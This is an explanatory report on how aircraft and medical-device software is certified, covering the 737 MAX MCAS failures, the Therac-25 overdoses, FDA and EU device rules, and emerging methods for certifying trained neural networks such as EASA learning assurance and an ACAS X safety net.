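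Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the FAA ordered operators to update the flight manual with instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Based on preliminary evidence, the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought both accidents involved an interaction between the sensor and MCAS that left the stabiliser badly out of position. Authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

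### How Boeing assessed the risk

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as hazardous in the rarely used part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres) that the function was designed for, and as major, a less severe category, in ordinary flight. The limit for a hazardous failure condition is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing met it by assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, so the system itself could fail as often as 10⁻⁴ per hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

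The classes depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would take one second to recognise the fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree in those four seconds, which pilots could easily correct. The times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no study that supported these times and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

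Boeing also assumed that a second or third activation would be no worse than the first, because the crew would restore the stabiliser each time. Its analysis gave too little weight to the other cockpit warnings that a bad sensor would set off while the crew was trying to understand why the stabiliser was moving. At the level of the whole aircraft, engineers had studied only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. They had already rated that combination catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis when they added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not cover a false reading from one sensor alone, which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

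Boeing based its failure analysis of MCAS on Revision C of the system's requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low-speed values, but Boeing considered high speed the critical case and did not update the safety assessment. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

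None of this was a programming error, because a tester working from Revision E would enter a high angle of attack, see the stabiliser move nose-down and record a pass. If Boeing had classed unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because a principle of airliner certification is that no single failure should cause a catastrophe.

One piece of software on the MAX did depart from its approved design. The "AOA Disagree" alert should have told pilots when the two sensors differed. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee, complained to the Transportation Department's inspector general that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. They wrote, citing the committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020, that Boeing had kept building aircraft with the fault and had concealed it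 from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. The alert could not have stopped MCAS, but it would have given a crew a clue to the cause.

### What the FAA knew

Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) summed up the panel's conclusion as Boeing's failure to brief regulators adequately. The detailed findings describe poor listening by the FAA as well as poor disclosure by Boeing. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in pieces, much of it as amendments to documents about the previous 737, and nobody at the agency could easily put it together. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, while the assumptions behind it stayed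 in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs did not fully understand the system either.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences from the tanker were large enough that Boeing should have drawn the FAA's attention to the function. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* that the FAA was relying on Boeing to do so.

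The rules for modified aircraft further limited the review. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as a change to a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, an applicant has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but the sensors fell outside the reassessment because they were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them.

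The FAA at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, but that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Both can be true because the process allowed an aircraft to pass based on an out-of-date safety assessment.

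### The 2020 Act and the argument over delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but added conditions. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can act on safety-critical functions without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the individual members of company units. It may not delegate findings about a critical design feature of an airliner until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The Act also allows larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had recently settled two cases, both involving allegations of such pressure, for $1.21 million.

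The FAA has since carried out much of the programme. A 2024 rule requires aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are organised procedures for finding hazards and acting on them. The revised regulation on system safety assessments, which the panel had urged the FAA to speed up, took effect the same year. In February 2024, an expert panel called for by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and made retaliation against members harder, though managers could still retaliate through pay and lay-off rankings.

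The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021. The FAA agreed to all of them, but two were still open in June 2026. One concerns the FAA group that evaluates how crews will operate and train for an aircraft. The other asks the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs. The MAX's sensors had escaped attention because of this gap in the rule.

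Critics disagree about how much should change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that the amount of delegation does not endanger safety if the FAA is closely enough involved. It wanted more experienced staff in the FAA office, open contact between unit members and FAA engineers, and direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas, which could mean that the FAA keeps more of the approvals. The Department of Transportation OIG doubted whether the FAA could reliably spot the next serious risk through its supervision, and found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members' independence. These findings are the strongest argument for having company engineers decide less. In a statement from the House Transportation Committee (2021), Larsen called the certification process "deeply flawed", and DeFazio called the MAX's approval a "fundamental indictment" of it. However,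 they asked for quick implementation of an Act that leaves the company units in place.

The FAA would need far more than 24 engineers to take back all the work, and doing so would not guarantee independence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that during the MAX's recertification Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The MAX case better supports a narrower change, in which the regulator itself examines the safety assessment of any function that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Even that would have depended on better information from Boeing. An FAA engineer who had kept the MCAS documents would have been reading an assessment of Revision C, and would have had to find out that the aircraft would fly with Revision E.

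## How do regulators vet the software in medical devices?

Medical-device regulators expect a manufacturer to work out how its device could hurt somebody, control each risk and keep records showing that the controls work. Officials or private assessors read some of the records before the device goes on sale. The FDA extended its procedures to software after a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing three.

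### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a metal target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter that evened out the rays absorbed most of them. For electron treatment, a turntable moved magnets into the beam to spread the electrons, and for X-ray treatment it moved in the target and filter. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position, no target or filter would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

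The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and official memos. One person had written the software over several years, reusing routines from older machines and leaving very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining programming errors, assuming that testing had reduced them. It still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explaining the figure.

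The error that killed two patients in Tyler, Texas, was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e" for electron. She was back at the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program then went wrong in four steps:

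1. One task had already set the beam for X-rays and begun to adjust several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. That task looked for corrections only while it adjusted the first magnet, so it missed the operator's change.
3. A second task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. When the magnets were ready, the first task checked whether the cursor had ever reached the bottom of the screen. It had, so the program treated the entry as complete. Nothing compared the beam with the turntable.

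The operator saw "beam ready" and turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a reading far below the prescribed dose, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to call for help. Later simulations indicated that the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, rather than the prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the accident.

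AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had already overdosed three patients at other hospitals. When a hospital physicist in Georgia asked whether such an overdose was possible, AECL's engineers told him it was not. After an accident in Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and told hospitals that its repair had cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked about a third patient's burn, AECL replied that no malfunction could have caused it. Staff there X-rayed the woman's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks on her skin. The hospital's physicist later said that the claimed improvement had persuaded them to rule out the machine.

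In Tyler, AECL's engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the entry. AECL reproduced it only after Hager told its engineer to type quickly.

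The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL was still revising the plan in January 1987 when a different software error caused the machine to overdose another patient, in Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. After this accident, according to Leveson and Turner, an FDA official wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency's device centre to find every way the software could fail. The FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment, and it insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

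The older Therac-20 provides the best evidence about the interlocks missing from the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew on his Therac-20 whenever new students practised on it, and traced this to the same editing error that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive.

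### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA judges a product's intended use mainly from what the maker says about it. An app sold for calculating insulin doses is therefore a medical device, but a general spreadsheet program does not become one when a patient uses it to do the same calculation.

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandage | Most need no FDA review before sale |
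| II | Moderate | Infusion pump | 510(k) clearance or De Novo classification |
| III | High | Implanted pacemaker | Premarket approval |

For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The Therac-25 reached the market this way, so moving protections from hardware into software did not by itself trigger a stricter review.

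Premarket approval requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA sets conditions for each new kind, and the first device of that kind can then serve as a predicate for others.

Automated insulin delivery has gone through all three routes. In 2016 the FDA gave premarket approval to Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system that adjusted a patient's background insulin automatically from glucose readings. In 2019 it authorised a controller program from Tandem Diabetes Care through De Novo classification. Later manufacturers can compare their controllers with Tandem's to seek 510(k) clearance, which is quicker and cheaper than premarket approval.

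### The quality system

The manufacturer also needs a quality system, meaning procedures for designing, making and correcting its products. The FDA exempts most class I devices from the design requirements, but not those automated with software.

Since 2 February 2026 the FDA's quality-system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for makers of medical devices, making it binding in the United States. IEC 62304, the software standard, remains voluntary. ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to plan the design, record what the device must do, review and test the result, and control later changes. European notified bodies already audited manufacturers against it, so a company that sells in both Europe and the United States can now run one quality system with a few American additions. FDA inspectors can now also see internal audit reports and management reviews, which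 companies could withhold under the old regulation.

### Risk management and the software life cycle

Most manufacturers manage risk under another international standard, ISO 14971. They list the hazards and the sequences of events that could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduce the risks that are too high. Under the standard, they should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures such as interlocks, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. They must keep collecting information after the device is on sale and revise the analysis if that information contradicts it.

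IEC 62304 describes the work that software developers should do and sorts software into three safety classes. Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if protections outside the software make the resulting risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is class B if the worst harm is a minor injury, and class C if the worst harm is death or serious injury.

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
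|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work and write requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the complete software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verify individual units and test them together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write and check a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |

For software in all three classes, developers must also manage versions, resolve reported problems and maintain the software after release. The standard has no equivalent of MC/DC, and manufacturers decide how much of the code their tests should cover.

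The FDA sets a device's documentation level without considering protections against software failure, but IEC 62304 lets a manufacturer consider protections outside the software when assigning a safety class. If the standard had existed in the 1980s, the hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 might have put its editing software in class A, the lowest. The same routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks, would have been in class C, the highest. Both machines would need Enhanced documentation under the FDA's 2023 guidance.

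Manufacturers have built their procedures around the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, amended in 2015. A proposed second edition failed in 2021, and the committee's newer drafts replace the standard's three safety classes with two levels of rigour.

### What the FDA asks to see

The 2023 guidance covers ten items. Every submission needs nine of them: a reason for the chosen documentation level, a description of the software, the risk management file, the software requirements, diagrams of the architecture, an account of how the company develops and maintains its software, test records, a history of tested versions and a list of known, unfixed faults. For each fault on that list, the manufacturer has to explain its effect on safety and why leaving it is acceptable.

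The tenth item, a detailed design specification, is needed only for Enhanced documentation, although Fulmer and colleagues say that manufacturers submitting Basic documentation should keep the specification on file in case a reviewer asks for it. Enhanced submissions also include the procedures and results for tests of individual units and of units working together. For Basic documentation, a summary of those tests is enough.

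A draft of the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2021 Draft FDA Guidance* (2021), would have required Enhanced documentation for every class III device. The final version lets a manufacturer make a detailed case for Basic documentation instead. Some commenters also complained that the draft had little about machine learning.

The FDA does not prescribe how to write software. In a webinar recorded in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), officials told developers to use whichever method works best for them. They expected a competent company to have the listed documents already, because developers normally produce them as they work.

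These rules apply to general-purpose software when a manufacturer builds it into a device. The draft defined such "off-the-shelf" software as a component whose life cycle the device maker cannot claim to control completely, and gave operating systems as an example. The device maker has to account for the operating system's risks, while the company that wrote the operating system has no obligations to the FDA.

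### A dose calculation, from hazard to submission

An invented, simplified insulin pump shows how the records connect. Before a meal, the pump suggests a dose from the carbohydrate the patient is about to eat, the patient's blood glucose and the insulin still active from earlier doses:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

Suppose the patient plans to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. The patient's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 100, and one unit lowers glucose by 50. Three units are still active from a dose of six units two hours earlier. The pump should suggest 6 + 2 − 3 = 5 units.

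If the patient has just changed the battery and the pump has lost its record of the earlier dose, it will take the active insulin to be zero and suggest 8 units. The extra three units could lower the patient's glucose by another 150, from a target of only 100, and cause seizures, coma or death. The manufacturer's records might then contain these entries:

- Hazard H-4: too much insulin, because the pump loses its dose history when the power fails.
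- Control RC-12: store every dose in memory that keeps its contents without power, and switch the calculator off if the record is unreadable.
- Control RC-13: use a separate processor to block any dose above a limit that the doctor sets.
- Requirement SRS-31: after a restart, subtract the active insulin from all earlier doses. If the dose history is missing or damaged, suggest no dose and tell the patient why.
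- Test ST-88: deliver six units, wait two hours, remove and replace the battery, then enter 60 grams and a glucose of 200. Expected result: 5 units.
- Test ST-89: repeat ST-88 with a damaged dose history. Expected result: no suggestion.

RC-13 alone would not be enough. If the doctor has set the limit at 10 units, the second processor will let the wrong dose of 8 through.

ST-88 and ST-89 are part of verification. The manufacturer must also validate the pump, which means checking that the finished device meets patients' needs in realistic use. A patient who cannot tell "3 units active" from "3 units suggested" could take the wrong dose from a pump that passes every verification test.

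A failure could kill a patient, so the manufacturer sends Enhanced documentation, including the risk table, the requirement, the design and the results of both tests. The FDA's reviewer follows the links between them and can ask for more, but normally does not run the software. No entry covers a patient who flies east and moves the pump's clock forward six hours, after which the pump could treat the three active units as used up. A careful reviewer might notice the omission, but one who did not think of time zones would see a complete set of passed tests.

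### Inspections, injury reports and recalls

The FDA's other powers cover some of what document review misses. Its inspectors visit manufacturers to check whether they follow their own quality systems. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In the 1980s hospitals did not have to report these, and the FDA apparently did not learn of the first Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia, until after the accidents in Tyler.

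In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that the FDA heard of less than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. That total includes malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the figure doesn't show what share of the deaths the FDA missed. In 1990 Congress required hospitals and similar facilities to report too.

When a device on sale proves dangerous, the manufacturer usually recalls it voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall in serious cases. A recall may involve correcting the software rather than returning the device. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, for products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. After the Ontario accident, the FDA put a recall of the Therac-25 in Class II, for harm that is temporary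 or unlikely to be serious, but the machine was eventually subject to a Class I recall.

### Fewer reviewers

The FDA staff who review devices also help classify recalls and follow injury reports, and the agency lost many of them in 2025. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* cites a trade association's estimate that the government laid off at least 180 of the device centre's roughly 2,000 workers. Others retired or found new jobs. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the centre had 2,260 employees in 2024 and, by ProPublica's count, had lost about 22 percent of its workforce by August 2025. The centre left staff numbers out of its next annual report.

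The centre's output did not fall in 2025. It received 21,780 submissions, up from 20,727 the year before, authorised 124 novel devices, up from 120, and expected to meet its targets for review times. These figures measure speed and volume, so they would not show whether reviewers were reading less closely. Lawyers for manufacturers told MedTech Dive that deficiency letters had become less detailed and that new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions halfway through a review. The lawyers are not impartial, because their clients want quick and predictable decisions, but an anonymous FDA reviewer also described divisions that had lost all their team leaders.

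The FDA began hiring again in 2026. Michelle Tarver, who directs the device centre, spoke in October of a "recruiting tear", according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Tarver*. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency as a whole still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November. A former manager at the centre estimated that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so many of those hired in 2026 will not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029.

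### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has no central agency that clears devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, the manufacturer determines the device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III) and, above class I, hires a notified body, which national authorities designate and supervise. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system. It also examines the technical documents for each class III device and a sample of those for most other devices. It then issues a certificate and audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and it must sometimes visit unannounced.

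Classification rule 11 of the regulation covers software. A program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is class I. Software that drives a device takes the device's class, so the calculator inside the insulin pump would have the same class as the pump. A separate app with the same formula would fall under rule 11 and could well be class III.

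Under the previous directive, much stand-alone software was class I, so rule 11 required many small developers to use a notified body for the first time. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the regulation that would move some software back into lower classes and end the five-year limit on certificates. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the changes before they take effect.

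A notified body depends on fees from the companies it assesses, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one in Boeing's certification unit. The notified body's staff at least work for a separate company, but a manufacturer can choose which notified body to approach.

| | Aircraft software (US) | Device software (US) | Device software (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit approved | Aircraft, engine, propeller or item of equipment | Device, which may consist only of software | Device, which may consist only of software |
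| Who reviews | FAA staff and authorised company engineers | FDA staff | Notified body, or the maker alone for most class I software |
| How rigour is graded | Software levels A to E | Device class for the route, Basic or Enhanced for the documents | Device class |
| After approval | FAA approves design changes and can order repairs or ground aircraft | Inspections, injury reports and recalls. The maker first judges whether a change needs new clearance | Yearly audits, incident reports to national authorities |

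The two American regulators also differ in staffing. The FAA assigned 45 people to supervise Boeing's certification unit alone. In 2024 the FDA's device centre received about nine submissions for each of its employees, who also had to monitor the devices already on sale. Some submissions are small, but a reviewer with that workload cannot follow a project from first plans to final tests as an FAA engineer can.

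## Can these methods certify software that was trained on data?

Existing methods can certify trained software only in part. The FDA already allows many devices that contain a trained model onto the market, because it can judge them by their results on patients. Aviation authorities rely more on tracing code back to requirements, which doesn't work for trained models, and they have so far issued only preliminary guidance and draft rules.

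### Where the chain breaks

A neural network is a program that multiplies its inputs by a large set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the results, layer after layer. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers.

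A manufacturer that wants a neural network to find the runway in a camera image can write a high-level requirement for the whole network, such as a limit on the error in the runway's position. It cannot write a low-level requirement for any one of the network's many thousands of weights, and a reviewer cannot tell whether a weight of 0.0382 is right. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA about a planned standard, identifies this as the gap in current certification, because the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to what the function needs.

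Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because any unintended behaviour is in the weights, which coverage does not measure. The code of a simple network consists of loops that multiply and add, plus a step that replaces negative sums with zero. One ordinary image will usually run every statement and produce both positive and negative sums, so that step goes both ways. Because the step has only one condition, the same image also gives MC/DC for it. If the manufacturer retrained the network on wrongly labelled images, the code would be identical and the same test would still give full coverage.

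### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which relies on evidence about the data and training instead of evidence about a design written by people. EASA takes this approach because a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it, as it explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the network has to work, such as daylight and a minimum visibility. It collects data that represent those conditions, trains the network, verifies it, installs it on the target computer and verifies it again. It must also establish an upper limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs than on the training data, and show that the network's output stays stable in rare situations.

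That limit is hard to establish. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA accepts that the limits statistical theory provides are usually too loose for large networks. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a network errs on fewer than one image in 100,000, a tester must run it on about 300,000 independent images without an error, and the result holds only for images from the same conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use, so how to meet its objectives remains an open question.

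EASA set out learning assurance in a concept paper. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under their oversight. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first attempt to turn these ideas into rules. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It is generic, and a second proposal is supposed to adapt it to particular fields. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on the second proposal for 2026 and the resulting decisions for 2027. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward such requirements, but EASA's paper of the same month listed only the 2025 proposal.

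In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the paper to cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and operations with no human present.

### The unfinished standard

Manufacturers would also need an industry standard, like DO-178C for ordinary code. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body behind ED-12C, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

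According to the committee's presentation, the first issue will cover only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed once the system is in use, and only software up to Level C, whose failure would be major but not hazardous. It leaves out information security and human factors. The Level C limit is a deliberate guard against the uncertainties of a new technique, but it excludes the functions on which lives most directly depend.

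The FAA has issued its own initial guidance, and the committee presented its draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European approaches as "complementary, yet presently different", and suggests that the two may have to coexist if the agencies cannot harmonise them. A manufacturer can use the same standard in America and Europe for ordinary software, but might have to prepare two sets of evidence for trained software.

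### A network with a safety net

One aviation example comes close to a full proof. ACAS X is the newest generation of collision-avoidance systems, which warn pilots about nearby aircraft and tell them how to avoid a collision. Engineers calculated a score for each possible instruction in each situation on a grid of positions, speeds and times, and stored the scores in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version for drones exceeds 2 gigabytes. The latest version of one widely used flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory.

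A neural network trained to reproduce the table is far smaller, but it sometimes gives a different instruction, which could steer an aircraft towards the other one. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tackled this with what they call a safety net. They used simplified open-source versions of the system and worked in four steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table. Developers normally hold some data back for testing, but here they already had every input the networks would receive, so they wanted the networks to memorise the answers.
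2. Run the networks at every grid point and compare each instruction with the table's.
3. Store every point where the two differ, with the correct instruction, in a small correction table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look there first. If the point is in the correction table, use the stored instruction. Otherwise, use the network's.

| | Horizontal version (turns) | Vertical version (climbs and descents) |
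|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the correction table | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Without the correction table, the vertical networks would give the wrong instruction at about 810,000 points. With it, the combined system matches the original table at every grid point. This holds however badly the networks were trained, because a worse network only needs a larger correction table. The lookup is ordinary software, which an applicant could write and verify under DO-178C.

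The guarantee covers only the grid points, not the values between them. The horizontal version uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, so an aircraft at 13 degrees gets the instruction for 9 degrees. The original table-based systems interpolate between entries and could therefore give a different instruction. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues ran their own checks on a workstation. An applicant would have to repeat them on the aircraft's computer, where slightly different arithmetic could change a close decision.

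The method also assumes the original table is correct. If an entry is wrong, the safety net reproduces the error, much as the spoiler code correctly implemented a bad system requirement.

Size is another open problem. The simplified horizontal version fixes both aircraft at about 118 knots (200 feet per second), while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A grid covering the full range would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the horizontal system, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. Christensen and colleagues expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger and do not present their figures as an estimate of its size.

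The safety net is a research project that no airliner uses. A European regulation of March 2025 opened the way for airliners to use ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X designed for them, but the standard system works from tables rather than a neural network. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong instruction could lead to a catastrophe. If a safety assessment put the network above Level C for that reason, the first issue of ED-324 would not apply to it.

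A safety net of this kind needs a table with the right answer for every input, and nobody has one for photographs. Many of the uses EASA is considering depend on cameras. The list in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes spotting other aircraft, runways and debris. Mathematical proof can help with small networks. The tool Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early ACAS X networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a large network that reads images, a manufacturer would have to combine tests on representative data with an independent check on the output, neither of which covers everything.

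### Trained software in medical devices

The FDA reviews medical devices that use trained software through the same routes as other devices: 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification and premarket approval. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them by 510(k) clearance. In 2018 it used De Novo classification to authorise IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In a trial at primary-care clinics, the program correctly identified about 87 percent of the patients who had the disease and about 90 percent of those who did not.

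Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable in a collision-avoidance system, but a clinic can accept that rate if many of its patients would otherwise have no eye examination. The FDA could also judge the program without an explanation of its weights, because the program has one purpose and one kind of input, and a trial can measure how often it is right. The result holds only for patients and cameras like those in the trial and for the weights the maker tested, so retraining may require a new review unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for such changes in advance.

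Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, fits this method less well. A chatbot that answers patients' questions has no single disease to detect, and a trial could cover only a tiny share of what patients might type. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, but set no requirements (FDA, 2026).

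The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach", according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The term suggests judging a system by how well it performs a range of tasks, much as examiners judge a doctor. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion among regulators. Their doubt has some basis, because in the United States the states license doctors while the FDA regulates products, and a program that passed something like a medical examination could concern both. Testing a language model this way is also harder, because an examiner can assume that a doctor who handles hard cases will also handle easy ones, but can't safely assume that of a language model.

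Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to create a separate regime for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues in *JAMA Health Forum* that the government should neither regulate these as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts backed the plan in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, too few to show how widely others share the view. A teaching hospital can check a model against its own patients every day, which a distant manufacturer cannot easily do. But a wrong diagnosis does a patient the same harm whoever built the model, and the hospital would be judging its own product.

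### Models with no fixed purpose

Both regimes assess software for a stated use. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can write a letter or suggest a diagnosis, and its maker need not specify a use. An aviation engineer could not assign the model a software level, or say which data would represent its operating conditions, without knowing which aircraft function depends on it.

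Under American law, a general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device, even if a patient asks it for an insulin dose. But a company that builds the same model into a product for diagnosing patients needs the FDA's permission for that product. It would presumably have to account for the model's risks, as it would for those of an off-the-shelf operating system. Some proposals would license the models themselves without requiring a stated use, but the licensing authority would then need another way to decide how much evidence is enough.

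## Does certification make software safer?

Certified aircraft software causes very few accidents. Certification probably helps, but nobody has measured how much. Crashes are too rare for researchers to use them to compare ways of writing software, and companies seldom publish their fault records. Medical devices have many more recorded faults, but the number depends heavily on how hard people look for them.

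### What the crash record covers

Supporters of DO-178 often say that no airliner has crashed because of software certified under it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, repeat the claim while arguing for a similar regime for AI. In 2015 Rushby went further, writing that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though he was not counting faulty requirements.

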